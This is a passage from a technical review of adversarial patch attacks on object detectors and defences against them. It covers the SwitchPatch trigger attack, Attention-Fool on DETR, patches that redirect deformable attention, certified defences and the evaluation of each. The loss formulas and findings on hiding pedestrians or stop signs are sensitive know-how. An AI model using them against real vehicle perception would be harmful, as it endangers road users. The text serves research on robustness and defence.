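α_k = (1/Z) · sum over i and j of ∂y/∂A_k(i, j)

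where Z is a normalising constant. The map is then

G(i, j) = max(0, sum over k of α_k · A_k(i, j))

Saha and colleagues point out that averaging over positions discards the location of the object. When they applied Grad-CAM to the detection of the right-most of three boats, it highlighted all three. Their modified version, DetGrad-CAM, multiplies each activation by the derivative at the same position:

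G̃(i, j) = max(0, sum over k of (∂y/∂A_k(i, j)) · A_k(i, j))

Suppose there is one channel with three positions, each with a boat and an activation of 5. The derivative is 0.9 at the rightmost boat and 0 at the other two. Grad-CAM averages the derivatives to 0.3, so each boat gets a value of 1.5. DetGrad-CAM gives the rightmost boat 4.5 and the others 0.

Saha and colleagues used these maps to see how much a detection depends on its surroundings. In their example pictures, detections by a version of YOLOv2 that they had trained to rely less on context depended less on the surroundings. They give no totals over a test set, so the examples don't measure the size of the difference.

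DetGrad-CAM is poorly suited to finding suppression because it replaces negative values with zero. If the activation on the patch is 10 and the derivative of the pedestrian's score there is −0.05, the product is −0.5 and the map shows 0. A patch that lowers her score would therefore be dark on the pedestrian's map, while a bright patch would suggest that its features support her score. The patch would be bright on a map for the false box on the wall. A reader therefore needs to know which output a map was computed for, and a map meant to reveal suppression has to keep the negative values.

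These problems affect the saliency analysis in *SwitchPatch* (Jiang, Wu and colleagues, 2025). The patch is on a stop sign and is designed to do nothing until another object, the trigger, appears nearby. In one test on COCO images, the trigger was a frisbee that did not overlap the sign. YOLOv5 missed the sign in 90.5% of cases with the frisbee present and detected it in 91.3% of cases without it. An ordinary object thus changed the detection of another object that it did not touch, although the patch itself was on the target rather than at a distance from it.

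With a real traffic cone as the trigger, the attack on YOLOv5 succeeded 95.5% of the time when the cone was within 5 centimetres of the sign and 51.5% of the time at 15 to 20 centimetres. Beyond 30 centimetres, the cone had a negligible effect. Jiang and colleagues suggest that the attack weakened with distance because the receptive field is limited and because they varied the cone's position too little when they optimised the patch. They did not separate the two effects, and an attacker could fix only the lack of variation.

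Jiang and colleagues then compared three photographs with their saliency maps, on which brighter areas contribute more to the result. Without the cone, the detector found the sign, and the sign was the brightest area. With the cone below the sign, the detector missed the sign, and the cone was brightest. In a third photograph, where the attack failed, both objects were fairly bright, but the sign was less bright than it was without the cone. They conclude that the attack works by shifting the model's attention from the sign to the cone. Because YOLOv5 is a convolutional detector, "attention" here means brightness on the map.

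With the failed attack included, the brightness of the sign in the maps seems to vary with the strength of the attack, but three photographs cannot establish a general pattern. The sign may be dark because the detector missed it, rather than the other way round, since a missed sign leaves no detection for the map to explain. Jiang and colleagues do not name the method behind their maps or say which output a map explains when the detector misses the sign. The cone could also be bright beside a sign without a patch, in which case its brightness would have little to do with the attack.

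Their theoretical analysis contains a more useful quantity, the Shapley interaction index, which measures how much the effect of one part of the picture depends on the presence of another. With only a patch and a cone, it reduces to four scores for the sign:

I = v(both) − v(patch only) − v(cone only) + v(neither)

Suppose the detector's confidence in the sign is 0.95 with neither the patch nor the cone present, 0.93 with only the patch, 0.94 with only the cone and 0.10 with both. The interaction is 0.10 − 0.93 − 0.94 + 0.95 = −0.82, so almost all of the drop in confidence depends on the patch and the cone appearing together. Jiang and colleagues use the index to argue that context can affect a nonlinear network's predictions, but their argument doesn't establish how strong the effect is or how far it reaches. Measuring the four scores in real pictures, with the cone at different distances,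 would show both without a saliency map.

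## Attention in transformer detectors

In a transformer, attention is a set of weights that the network computes and uses as it runs. For a convolutional detector, the word usually means brightness on a map that someone computes after the detector has run. A transformer's attention weights add up to 1 for each position in the picture, so if a patch takes a larger share, the rest of the picture gets a smaller one. A patch and a pedestrian can therefore compete for attention, whereas YOLO's objectness scores are separate and do not compete in this way.

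### A fixed total

DETR's convolutional network first turns the picture into a coarse grid of feature vectors, or tokens. A picture of 800 × 800 pixels gives 25 × 25 = 625 of them. Six encoder layers then update every token with information from all the others. In each layer, the network multiplies each token by three learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value. The dot product of token i's query and token j's key measures how well they match. Divided by the square root of d, the number of features in each vector, it gives a logit:

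z_ij = q_i · k_j / √d

The softmax function turns the logits of one query into weights,

a_ij = e^(z_ij) / (sum over all keys s of e^(z_is))

and the output for token i is the sum over j of a_ij · v_j. A token's key thus affects how much weight it gets, and its value is what it contributes.

Suppose a query has a logit of 0 for all 625 keys, so each key gets 0.16% of the weight. If the logit of one key rises to z, its weight becomes e^z / (e^z + 624). This weight reaches 50% when z is about 6.4 and 90% when z is about 8.6. More tokens give little protection, because the weight grows exponentially with the logit. With 2,500 tokens, a logit of about 7.8 gives one key 50% of the weight, and a logit of about 10.0 gives it 90%.

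A query on a pedestrian would normally have higher logits for other parts of her body than for the rest of the image. If ten tokens lie on her, each with a logit of 5, and all the others have a logit of 0, her tokens get 71% of the attention weight. If a patch on the far side of the image then produces a key with a logit of 10, that key gets 91% of the weight, and her tokens' share drops to 6% although their logits have not changed.

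The detector may still find a person even when the patch draws much of the attention. Each layer adds the attention output to the features of the person's token instead of replacing them, and several attention heads compute separate weights in parallel. The patch's effect also depends on the contents of its value vector.

### Why one key can match every query

A patch can affect the whole picture only if its key has a high logit for nearly all queries. Lovisotto and colleagues studied when this is possible, using artificial tokens whose features are random numbers with mean μ and variance 1. The query matrix multiplies every feature by −w, and the key matrix by w. The attacker can change each feature of one token by at most ε, and succeeds if the attention weight on that token's key is at least 0.99 for at least 95% of queries.

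In this setting, the queries form a cluster around −wμ and the keys form one around wμ. If μ is close to zero, the clusters overlap, and moving a key towards some queries moves it away from others. If μ is far from zero, all the queries lie in roughly the same direction from the key, so a single shift brings it closer to all of them. For a positive μ, lowering every feature of the token by ε raises its average logit by

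w² · μ · ε · √d

This matches the simulations, in which the attacker could succeed with a smaller ε when the weights were larger, the tokens had more features or the mean was farther from zero.

The opposite signs of the two matrices favour the attacker, so the result matters only if trained networks behave similarly. Lovisotto and colleagues give some evidence that they do. The normalisation layers before attention usually add learned offsets, which move the mean away from zero. Training also makes the weights much larger. The largest singular value of the combined query and key matrices, the most they can stretch a vector, was about 1.3 in an untrained DETR encoder and between 7.9 and 49.8 in a trained one.

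Lovisotto and colleagues argue that softmax keeps ordinary attacks from discovering how easily attention can be redirected. The derivative of a weight a with respect to its own logit is a(1 − a), which is tiny when a is close to 0 or 1. In the example with 625 tokens, raising a logit from 0 to 1 increases the weight only from 0.16% to 0.43%, whereas raising it from 6 to 7 increases it from 39% to 64%. An optimisation that starts with the logit near 0 gains almost nothing from its first increases to the logit, so it mostly changes the patch's value instead.

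The researchers measured this by comparing the gradient through the attention weights with the gradient through the values. The gradient through the weights was typically about 20 times smaller in image classifiers and in DETR's inner encoder layers. It was only about five times smaller in DETR's first encoder layer, which they went on to attack, so the argument is weakest for that layer.

Their attack, Attention-Fool, bypasses softmax by rewarding the logits directly:

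L = average over all queries i of z_ip

where p is the token at the centre of the patch. A step from 0 to 1 now counts as much as a step from 6 to 7. For DETR, they apply this loss only to the first encoder layer and use the head where it is highest. They suspect that this layer is fragile because the convolutional network can pass it very large activations, which fits with the large feature norms that Yu and colleagues found in classifiers.

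### A corner patch against DETR

Lovisotto and colleagues tested the attack on 100 COCO images, scaled so that the shorter side was 800 pixels. The patch was 64 × 64 pixels, less than 0.64% of the image, and was centred at pixel (80, 80), near the top left corner. They left out boxes that lay mostly on the patch. The ordinary loss in their comparison pushes DETR's outputs towards "no object", so it rewards missed objects but not false boxes. They also tried the attention loss, both alone and added to the ordinary loss.

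The table gives mAP for four versions of DETR, which use a ResNet with 50 or 101 layers as the convolutional network. The DC5 versions have a feature map with twice the resolution, so they have at least 2,500 tokens.

| Detector | Clean | Ordinary loss | Ordinary and attention loss | Attention loss only | Both losses, one token restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DETR-R50 | 53.00 | 34.91 | 21.03 | 29.52 | 51.85 |
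| DETR-DC5-R50 | 54.25 | 17.67 | 7.34 | 15.03 | 52.92 |
| DETR-R101 | 54.41 | 31.76 | 2.07 | 2.05 | 48.85 |
| DETR-DC5-R101 | 56.74 | 34.71 | 4.19 | 10.18 | 56.61 |

Adding the attention loss made the patch stronger on all four detectors. On the two with the 101-layer network, the attention loss lowered mAP by about 30 more points, and DETR-R101 had the lowest score, 2.07, down from 31.76 without it. The attention loss alone also did more damage than the ordinary loss, even though it contains no boxes or classes. That advantage was less consistent with smaller patches. At 48 × 48 pixels, the attention loss alone left DETR-R50 at 42.19, about the same as the ordinary loss at 42.08, but it still lowered DETR-R101 to 12.85.

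Badly placed boxes cannot explain the result for DETR-R101. COCO's mAP is the mean over ten IoU thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95, so a score of 2.07 means that mAP at the 0.5 threshold is at most 20.7. DETR-R50's score of 21.03 sets no such bound, so that detector may still have found many objects but placed their boxes less accurately. Nobody counted the missed objects for either detector. False boxes away from the patch could also have lowered the scores, although the ordinary loss discourages them.

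For the test in the last column of the table, Lovisotto and colleagues ran the convolutional network on the patched picture, replaced the one token of its feature map that the attention loss had targeted with the same token from the clean picture, and ran the rest of the detector. This recovered 30.8 of the 32.0 points lost to the patch on DETR-R50 and 46.8 of 52.3 on DETR-R101, so nearly all the damage to objects across the picture had passed through that one token in the corner. Neither Lee and Kolter nor Labarbarie and colleagues tried this test on YOLO.

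Patches made with the ordinary loss work differently. Restoring the same token raised DETR-R101's score only from 31.76 to 33.35. These patches presumably act through several of the tokens around them, so capturing attention with one key isn't the only way to make DETR miss objects.

Even for the attention patches, the test does not fully isolate the effect of attention. DETR computes a token's key and value from the same unit, so restoring that unit removes both the patch's high attention logits and its harmful content. Restoring only the key, while leaving the patch's value in place, would show how much of the damage depends on the attention weights.

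Lovisotto and colleagues optimised each patch for a single picture, which is a bigger limitation for a patch on a wall. They fixed the patch's position in advance and ran the optimisation for 1,000 iterations on that picture and its labels. They did not test a universal patch on DETR. A printed patch has to match queries in scenes the attacker has never seen, not just those in one known picture. Saha and colleagues' universal patches were nearly as strong on YOLOv2 as their per-image ones, but those patches targeted class probabilities, and attention may behave differently. The DETR comparison also lacks a plain or noisy control patch, though a square this small hides very little.

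*Localized Query Attack Toward Transformer-Based Visible Object Detectors* (2026) gives a reason to doubt that a universal patch would work as well. The researchers trained a patch to increase its attention scores with all other positions, but the scores changed mainly near the patch. They attribute this to objects and background having very different features, so that one patch can hardly match all of them. However, they base this on an example map, and their attack puts the patch on the target, so they did not measure how well DETR detects distant objects.

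The same paper suggests that DETR's decoder may weaken a patch's influence. Each decoder layer adds information from the encoder's tokens to the object queries. In later layers, the output became increasingly similar to what the queries already contained, so the encoder's tokens, including those from the patch, contributed less.

In *Investigating the Robustness and Properties of Detection Transformers (DETR) Toward Difficult Images*, Zou, Zhang and Wijaya (2023) pasted stickers of random size and position into 128 COCO images. They report that a sticker that overlapped no object did not affect the detection of the other objects, which seems to contradict Lovisotto and colleagues. In one example, DETR labelled the sticker a person with 96% confidence, but this false detection did not suppress the others. However, they describe no loss function for optimising the stickers, which may not have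 been designed to attack DETR, and they illustrate the claim with an example but give no count. The result is better evidence about conspicuous stickers in general than about patches optimised to capture attention.

### Deformable attention

In Deformable DETR and its successors, such as DINO, a query does not compare itself with every key. Each attention head reads the feature map at a small number K of sampling points, for example four, around a reference point p:

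output = sum over k from 1 to K of a_k · v(p + Δp_k)

The network computes the offsets Δp_k and the weights a_k from the features of the query's own token. The weights still add up to 1, but only over the sampled points.

This removes the shared target that Attention-Fool relies on. If none of the points for a query on the pedestrian lie on the patch, the patch gets a weight of exactly zero, however extreme its features are. To get any weight, the patch must move the points by changing the features at the pedestrian's position. It can do so only if it lies within the convolutional network's receptive field at that position, or if an earlier attention layer has already carried some of its influence there.

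Alam, Alouani and colleagues (2023), in *Attention Deficit is Ordered! Fooling Deformable Vision Transformers with Collaborative Adversarial Patches*, designed patches that move the points. Their loss contains the squared distance between each sampling point and a target location T,

(p + Δp_k − T)²

averaged over queries and points and summed over heads and layers, along with a term that raises the attention scores. They tried four attacks:

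- the inward attack pulls the points towards the target
- the outward attack pushes them away from it
- the standalone attack uses one patch that pulls the points to itself and also raises the detector's training loss
- the collaborative attack uses one patch to pull the points towards another, which contains the content that raises the training loss

The patches were optimised on 360 COCO images and tested on 40 others. They ranged from 12 × 12 to 48 × 48 pixels in 768 × 768 images. The standalone and collaborative attacks lowered the AP of Deformable DETR to 0% even with small patches, while the inward and outward attacks needed larger ones. An attack based mainly on Attention-Fool had little effect at any patch size, which supports the claim that deformable attention stops an attack from directing all queries to a single key.

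These results show that deformable attention does not make a detector immune to adversarial patches, but an AP of 0% does not prove that the detector missed every object. Alam and colleagues do not say whether they excluded boxes on the patch, and optimizing a patch to raise the training loss can favor false boxes, which also lower AP. However, false boxes alone could bring AP close to 0% only if they outranked the correct boxes in every class. The example pictures also show objects without boxes, so the detector probably missed many objects.

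The pixel values may be a more serious problem. Alam and colleagues add a perturbation of unlimited size to the picture and do not mention clipping the result to the valid range. Liu and colleagues did not clip their DPatch, and it became far weaker once Lee and Kolter did. If the same is true of the patches from Alam and colleagues, printed versions would probably do much less damage.

Adding more target patches made the attacks stronger, which Alam and colleagues attribute to the shorter distance from each pixel to the nearest target. Patches spread evenly over the image also worked better than patches placed at random. Deformable attention therefore seems to restore some of the protection that distance gives a pedestrian in a convolutional detector.

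A patch's distance from an object in the image matters less when a detector combines several cameras. Alam and colleagues also attacked MVDeTr, which merges seven views of the same area onto a common ground plane and allows sampling points for one view to lie in another. Patches in only some of the views, covering 0.1% of their combined area, reduced its detection accuracy to 0%. This measure counts both missed people and false detections, and the example images show both. In principle, though, a patch visible to only one camera could disrupt the detection of a person in another camera's view.

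### Corrupting attention without a patch

A patch that captures attention makes objects lose it, but objects can also lose attention when no single token gains it. Jayasundara, Mohamed and colleagues (2026), in *Corrupting Attention*, changed pixels across the whole picture, each by at most 8 brightness levels out of 255, to disrupt the attention of DETR's encoder. They first run the detector on the clean picture and select the tokens inside its confident boxes. For each of these tokens they compute a target set of logits Z*, and then optimise the perturbation δ to minimise

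average over heads, selected tokens and keys of (Z(x + δ) − Z*)²

The loss contains no boxes, classes or scores.

The simplest target sets all logits to 0, so that attention spreads evenly. In ten steps, this lowered the mAP of DETR-R50 from 42.1 to 0.97 on the 5,000 pictures of COCO's validation set. Random noise with the same limit only lowered it to 39.9. Three other targets worked nearly as well:

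| Target for the attention of object tokens | DETR-R50 | DINO-Swin-L |
|---|---|---|
| Clean picture | 42.1 | 56.8 |
| Random noise | 39.9 | 56.2 |
| Equal weights | 0.97 | 4.73 |
| Reversed order of logits | 1.28 | 1.44 |
| Peak moved to the key with the lowest logit | 2.48 | 1.59 |
| Logits shuffled between keys | 2.58 | 9.22 |

DINO uses deformable attention, so the attack on it changes the weights of the sampled points. *Adversarial Attention Perturbations for Large Object Detection Transformers* (Yahn, Tekin and colleagues, 2025) had introduced an earlier whole-image attack that targets the detector's output. With the same limit and number of steps, that attack reached 4.1 on DETR-R50 and 7.3 on DINO-Swin-L.

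The study also supports Lovisotto and colleagues' argument about gradients. When Jayasundara and colleagues used the equal-weights attack on the last encoder layer, where it was most effective, DETR-R50's mAP was 0.97 if they optimised the logits before softmax and 7.96 if they optimised the weights after it. Targeting only the first layer, as Attention-Fool does, left an mAP of 3.60.

The most relevant result for patches is that equal attention weights are enough to break detection. In the earlier example, spreading the pedestrian query's attention evenly would reduce the share on the pedestrian's tokens from 71% to 1.6%. That is less than the 6% left when the patch captured 91%, even though no token would get more than 0.16%. A patch could therefore, at least in theory, suppress a detection without drawing much attention to itself, so an attention map that shows little attention on the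 patch does not prove that the patch is harmless.

The study does not show that a small patch can do this. The perturbation changes every pixel, including those on the objects, so it can alter an object's features directly. A patch on the wall can affect the pedestrian's token only through the convolutional network or earlier attention layers.

It is also unclear how much of the damage comes from attention itself. The loss targets only the logits, but changing pixels to alter the logits also changes the values and other features. Jayasundara and colleagues could test this by running DETR on the attacked picture with the attention weights from the clean one. If the detector found the objects again, the corrupted weights would be the cause.

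Their comparison with earlier attacks lists a score of 21.0 for Attention-Fool and 0.97 for their own attack. These scores do not show which attack exploits attention better, because the tests differed. For Attention-Fool, Lovisotto and colleagues changed less than 1% of each image, used 100 images, left out boxes on the patch, and started from a clean score of 53.00 rather than 42.1. Their patch also reached a score of 2.07 on DETR-R101.

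### Comparison with convolutional detectors

The evidence doesn't establish that transformers are much more vulnerable to distant patches than convolutional detectors are. Lovisotto and colleagues nearly eliminated DETR-R101's correct detections with a patch that covered less than 0.64% of the picture, whereas Saha and colleagues lowered YOLOv2's mAP by about 21 points with one that covered almost 6%. But the two tests used different datasets, and Saha and colleagues attacked one class at a time with far fewer iterations per picture. MohajerAnsari and colleagues' attacks succeeded less often on the transformer YOLOS than on YOLOv5 or Faster R-CNN, though their patches may have been on the target.

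Zou and colleagues ran three detectors on pictures with stickers and reported an mAP of 0.512 for DETR, 0.548 for YOLOv5 and 0.495 for Faster R-CNN. Without clean scores for the same pictures, these numbers do not show which detector's mAP fell the most.

Image classifiers allow a closer comparison. Lovisotto and colleagues attacked several with patches of 16 × 16 pixels. A patch in the corner lowered the accuracy of the convolutional ResNet-50 from 80.6% to 49.0%, and that of the transformer ViT-B from 85.0% to 0.1%. Moving the patch to the centre, where it is closer to most objects, lowered ResNet-50's accuracy further, to 31.1%, but left ViT-B's almost unchanged at 0.2%. This fits the idea that distance protects convolutional networks more than transformers with full attention. However, these models were classifiers, not detectors, and the attack on the transformers used an extra loss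 designed for them.

Attacks also transfer poorly between the two kinds of detector. In *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Detection Transformers*, Nazeri, Zhao and Pisu (2024) found that whole-image perturbations made for one version of DETR worked well on other versions but much less well on Faster R-CNN. Jayasundara and colleagues found that perturbations made on DETR-R50 lowered the mAP of a DINO with the same type of convolutional network from 49.2 to 12.19, so different forms of attention do not prevent transfer. Neither result is about patches, and Nazeri and colleagues point out that Lovisotto and colleagues did not test whether their patches transfer.

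Liang and colleagues offer the most direct comparison of recent detectors, because they used one procedure for all of them. They include RT-DETRv2, a transformer built for speed, and detectors that accept any class name as text, namely the transformer Grounding DINO and the convolutional YOLO-World. The patch lies on the only person in each picture, so the results do not measure contextual effects. They do show whether a successful attack leaves a box on the patch. The table gives the percentage of pictures in which the patch made the detector lose the person, and divides these failures by where the detector's boxes were. In each cell, the first figure is for ordinary photographs and the second for street scenes:

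| Detector | All failures | No box | Box on the patch | Box elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO11s | 78.3 / 86.1 | 72.8 / 81.5 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 5.5 / 4.6 |
| YOLO26s | 65.3 / 38.7 | 62.2 / 31.0 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 3.1 / 7.6 |
| RT-DETRv2 | 61.9 / 80.4 | 53.5 / 61.2 | 0.0 / 0.5 | 8.4 / 18.7 |
| YOLO-World | 18.2 / 25.3 | 15.6 / 22.4 | 0.7 / 0.3 | 1.8 / 2.6 |
| Grounding DINO (tiny) | 63.6 / 62.1 | 49.4 / 8.8 | 3.4 / 16.6 | 10.8 / 36.7 |
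| Grounding DINO (base) | 54.9 / 40.2 | 29.9 / 1.4 | 10.7 / 18.0 | 14.3 / 20.9 |

Neither type of detector is consistently more robust. RT-DETRv2 failed slightly less often than YOLO26s on photographs from the datasets used to train the patches, but about twice as often on street scenes from another dataset. RT-DETRv2 uses attention, but when it stopped detecting the person, it almost never put a box on the patch. The same was true of the two YOLO models with a fixed list of classes.

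Grounding DINO produced many more boxes on the patch, especially in street scenes, and many that were classed as "elsewhere". Some of the latter may still lie partly on the person, because a box is classed this way whenever its IoU with the person and its IoU with the patch are both below 0.5. Part of the difference may come from the confidence threshold, which was 0.3 for Grounding DINO and 0.5 for RT-DETRv2. But YOLO-World also used 0.3 and put almost no boxes on the patch, which suggests that the threshold is not the whole explanation.

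## Tests that change the scene or limit the detector's use of context

Lovisotto and colleagues intervened inside DETR by restoring a single token. Other researchers have changed what is in the scene or limited how much of it a detector can use.

### Ordinary objects in unusual places

Rosenfeld, Zemel and Tsotsos (2018) found in *The Elephant in the Room* that an ordinary, unoptimised object can change the detection of objects it does not touch. They cut an object out of one COCO picture along its outline, pasted it into another and moved it across in steps of 10 pixels. They ran the detector on every version, about a thousand for a typical picture.

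"The Elephant in the Room" places an elephant at different positions in an image of a living room. A strong version of Faster R-CNN missed the elephant at several positions and labelled it a chair at another. Depending on where the elephant was, the detector also stopped detecting a cup or a book, or relabelled a chair as a couch.

To estimate how often this happens, they took 29 pictures and moved an object through each in steps of 5 pixels. At every position they matched the detector's boxes to those from the original picture, allowing matches only within a class, and computed

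S = (sum of the overlaps of matched boxes) / max(n_new − 1, n_old)

where n_old and n_new are the numbers of boxes before and after pasting, and the 1 allows for a box on the pasted object. If the original picture has four boxes and the detector loses one while the others stay exactly the same, S is 3/4. The table gives the percentage of positions where S fell below each threshold:

| Positions included | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
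|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 10.3 | 20.6 | 31.3 | 53.7 | 75.6 |
| Pasted object covers at most 20% of any other | 3.1 | 6.7 | 8.2 | 22.6 | 51.3 |
| Pasted object covers no other | 2.4 | 4.5 | 4.95 | 9 | 22.4 |

Most of the disturbance came from covering other objects, but some remained when the pasted object covered nothing. The figures in the last row are not suppression rates, because at the strictest thresholds a slight shift in a box is enough to count, and S can fall even when the detector still finds every original object. For example, if the detector draws two boxes on the pasted object and still finds the one original object, S is 1/2. The sample is also small, at 29 pictures.

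The detector's training images may not have included an elephant in a living room, so Rosenfeld and colleagues also copied objects to another place in the same picture. Detections still changed, so an unfamiliar combination of objects cannot be the only cause. The copies still had abrupt edges and sometimes hid part of another object, which may also have affected the detections.

They think the main cause is that the detector mixes features from an object with features from its surroundings. They tested this on one picture in which YOLOv3 labelled a partly hidden cat a zebra. Blacking out everything outside the cat's box did not change the label. When they also blacked out the non-cat pixels inside the box, the label changed to "cat". Filling the area outside the box with random noise then changed it to "dog". Pixels outside a box can therefore change its label, but this test replaced the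 entire surroundings rather than a small region.

Rosenfeld and colleagues also suggest that NMS can spread the effect of a pasted object to other detections. If the pasted object hides object A, the detector no longer draws A's box, so NMS may keep an overlapping box that it used to delete. This does not easily explain changes at positions where the pasted object hides no other object.

These results seem to conflict with one of Saha and colleagues' controls, in which pasting an ordinary object into the corner of each picture lowered YOLOv2's mAP only from 76.04% to 75.93%. But gains and losses for different classes partly cancelled out in that average. AP fell by 1.6 points for boats, for example, and rose by 1.0 for sofas. Saha and colleagues also tried only one position per picture, whereas Rosenfeld and colleagues tried hundreds and showed the most striking results.

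The two studies also use different confidence thresholds. In at least some of their examples, Rosenfeld and colleagues show only boxes with a confidence above 0.5, so a small loss of confidence can make an object disappear. The same loss can have little effect on the AP that Saha and colleagues measure at a threshold of 0.005. Both findings can therefore be right. An ordinary object beside the road may occasionally make a detector miss a distant pedestrian, but too rarely to change the average much, while an optimised patch in the same corner lowered mAP by about 20 points.

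### Detectors that use less context

If a patch hides distant objects by exploiting context, a detector that uses less context should be harder to attack. Saha and colleagues changed YOLOv2 in several ways to test this, and measured mAP with their universal patches, excluding boxes on the patch:

| Detector | Clean mAP | mAP with patch | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original YOLOv2 | 76.85 | 56.24 | 20.61 |
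| Later filters reduced to 1 × 1 | 59.55 | 59.57 | −0.02 |
| Training on out-of-context objects | 65.67 | 60.35 | 5.32 |
| Grad-Defense | 76.09 | 64.84 | 11.25 |
| Penalty on input pixels | 65.80 | 48.97 | 16.83 |
| Adversarial training, 30 iterations | 70.47 | 50.47 | 20.00 |
| Adversarial training, 2,000 iterations | 64.01 | 41.55 | 22.46 |

A 1 × 1 filter reads a single position of the feature map, so it cannot carry information from the patch's position to another object's. When all layers after the 16th used such filters, the patch had no measurable effect on mAP, and no class's AP changed by more than 1.3 points. With the original filters, the patch lowered AP for aeroplanes by almost 50 points.

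The patch's effect seems to depend on the later layers passing information across the picture. The patch had no effect on the modified detector, and that detector's low accuracy is unlikely to be the reason. One adversarially trained detector had a clean mAP of only 64.01%, and the patch still lowered it by 22.46 points.

The 17-point drop in clean mAP does not measure how much a detector needs context. Saha and colleagues point out that small filters shrink the receptive field by the same amount for every object, so it may no longer cover enough of a large one. AP fell from 76.96% to 43.04% for sofas and from 87.59% to 54.52% for trains, but only from 49.70% to 43.48% for bottles. Small filters also reduce the network's capacity.

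**Out-of-context training.** The second method changes the training pictures but not the network. Saha and colleagues took two random pictures, cut a labelled object out of one and pasted it at the same position in the other. They blurred its edges and deleted the labels of any objects it covered. A detector trained on such pictures learns that objects can appear in unusual settings, such as a cow in a kitchen, so it relies less on the setting to predict which objects are present.

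This reduced the drop from 20.6 points to 5.3, but clean mAP was 11 points lower. Detection of persons under attack did not improve: AP with the patch was 64.26%, compared with 65.20% for the original YOLOv2. The drop for persons was smaller mainly because the detector's clean AP was lower. For aeroplanes, however, AP under attack rose from 29.66% to 70.81%.

**Grad-Defense.** Saha and colleagues' main defence adds a term to the training loss that penalises a detection for depending on features outside its own box. For a detection with confidence y in a box B, they compute the derivative of y with respect to every activation A_k(i, j) in the 16th layer. They then add up the absolute values over the channels k, which gives one number per position:

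β(i, j) = sum over k of |∂y/∂A_k(i, j)|

Dividing by the total over all positions turns these numbers into shares that add up to 1:

β̂(i, j) = β(i, j) / (sum of β over all positions)

The extra loss is the share inside the box, with a minus sign:

L = − sum over (i, j) in B of β̂(i, j)

Suppose the values of β add up to 6 inside the pedestrian's box and 4 outside it. L is then −0.6. If training reduces the outside total to 1, L falls to about −0.86, and it reaches its minimum of −1 when nothing outside the box matters. Training minimises the sum of L and the usual YOLO loss. Unlike the filter change, this method adapts to the size of each object. L could also be used with unlabelled pictures.

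Grad-Defense lowered clean mAP by less than one point and removed nearly half of the patch's effect. The gain for persons under attack was again small, from 65.20% to 67.05%. Grad-Defense also raised mAP under attack from 55.42% to 61.31% when the patches were optimised for each picture.

It doesn't remove the whole effect, for two reasons. First, L relies on derivatives, which only capture the effect of small changes. Second, features in the 16th layer already combine information from many pixels, so a feature inside the pedestrian's box can carry traces of a patch just outside it, and L does not penalise that. Saha and colleagues also tried penalising derivatives with respect to the input pixels, which in principle solves the second problem, but that version performed much worse on both clean and attacked pictures.

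Xiang and Mittal (2021), in *DetectorGuard*, object that this defence was tested only against a non-adaptive patch in the corner. They are right about the corner, but "non-adaptive" seems too harsh, because Saha and colleagues state that they attacked each model separately, which means they optimised new patches on the defended detector. Nobody has proved that the defence would withstand a stronger attack.

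### Adversarial training, blurring and patch detection

Other defences target the patch rather than the detector's use of context. In adversarial training, the detector trains on attacked pictures so that it learns to ignore patches. Saha and colleagues tried this with patches optimised for 30 and for 2,000 iterations, and the 2,000-iteration version ran for almost six days. Both detectors had a lower mAP on clean pictures than the original, and new patches reduced their mAP by about as much. They consider the method unsuitable because each training patch takes so long to make. The results do not rule out that much longer training would work.

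Blurring every picture before detection raised mAP with the original patches from 56.24% to 71.53%, probably because it smoothed away fine detail that the patches needed. The benefit disappeared when Saha and colleagues accounted for the blur in making new patches. The same happened with their classifier for recognising patches, described earlier.

*SpaNN* held up better in a similar test, with patches on the objects themselves. Patches optimised to avoid recognition became harder to recognise, but they lost their effect on the detector even faster. However, recognising a patch only raises an alarm that something is wrong with the picture. It doesn't reveal a pedestrian in front of the car.

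### Masking and certified defences

Defences that stop one attack often fail against the next, so some researchers try to prove that a defence works whatever the patch contains. They report certified recall, the share of labelled objects for which the proof succeeds. A certified object is safe from any patch of the stated size in the stated positions, even if the attacker fully knows the defence. An object without a certificate may still be hard to hide.

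Xiang and Mittal's DetectorGuard runs an ordinary detector alongside a second network with a receptive field of only 33 × 33 pixels. The second network marks where it finds evidence of an object. If it marks an area where the ordinary detector has drawn no box, the system raises an alert.

As in *PatchGuard*, the proof relies on the small receptive field. A patch 32 pixels wide can alter only about eight of the 48 units in each row of the second network's grid. The system clips negative evidence to zero, so an attacker can at most reduce the evidence in those units to zero. The certification program simulates this reduction for every patch position and certifies the object if enough evidence for it always remains.

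The system is guaranteed either to detect part of the object or to raise an alert, so it may still fail to draw a box around a pedestrian. On the street scenes of KITTI, with YOLOv4 as the ordinary detector, certified recall was 30.6% for patches far from the object, 10.9% for patches close to it and 2.1% for patches over it. The figure for distant patches is probably low because the second network recognises few objects at all, since a distant patch hardly reaches the relevant units.

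DetectorGuard also raised false alerts on 1.7% of clean street pictures. At 30 frames per second, that rate would average one false alert every two seconds, although the alerts would probably come in clusters.

**Masking part of the picture.** *ObjectSeeker* (Xiang, Valtchanov and colleagues, 2022) recovers the missing object instead of only raising an alert. It draws 30 vertical and 30 horizontal lines across the picture. For each line, it masks everything on one side and runs an ordinary detector on the rest, then repeats this with the other side masked. This produces 120 masked pictures in addition to the original.

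Suppose the picture is 416 pixels wide, the patch ends at column 105, and the pedestrian's box runs from column 280 to column 320. One of the lines is at column 112. Masking everything to the left of it removes the whole patch and leaves the whole pedestrian visible, so the detector's output for the masked picture cannot depend on the patch.

The system then combines the results so that it doesn't report the same pedestrian dozens of times. It discards a box from a masked picture if more than 60% of the box's area lies inside a box of the same class from the full picture. It groups the remaining boxes by overlap and merges each group into one. The first step removes most of the duplicates if the detector finds the pedestrian in the full picture. If the patch hides her there, her boxes from the masked pictures remain, and the system merges them and still reports her.

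An attacker could try to produce a false box in the full picture that causes the system to discard the pedestrian's box. To do that, the false box must cover more than 60% of the box from the masked picture. If the masked box has area M, of which an area E lies outside the pedestrian's true box of area G, the false box must cover at least this fraction of her:

(0.6 · M − E) / G

When the masked box fits her exactly, the fraction is 0.6, so the false box covers most of her. When the masked box is twice her size and contains her, the fraction is 0.2. At three times her size, the fraction is negative, so the proof fails. For every patch position, the certification program checks that at least one mask hides the whole patch and leaves a box for which the fraction is positive.

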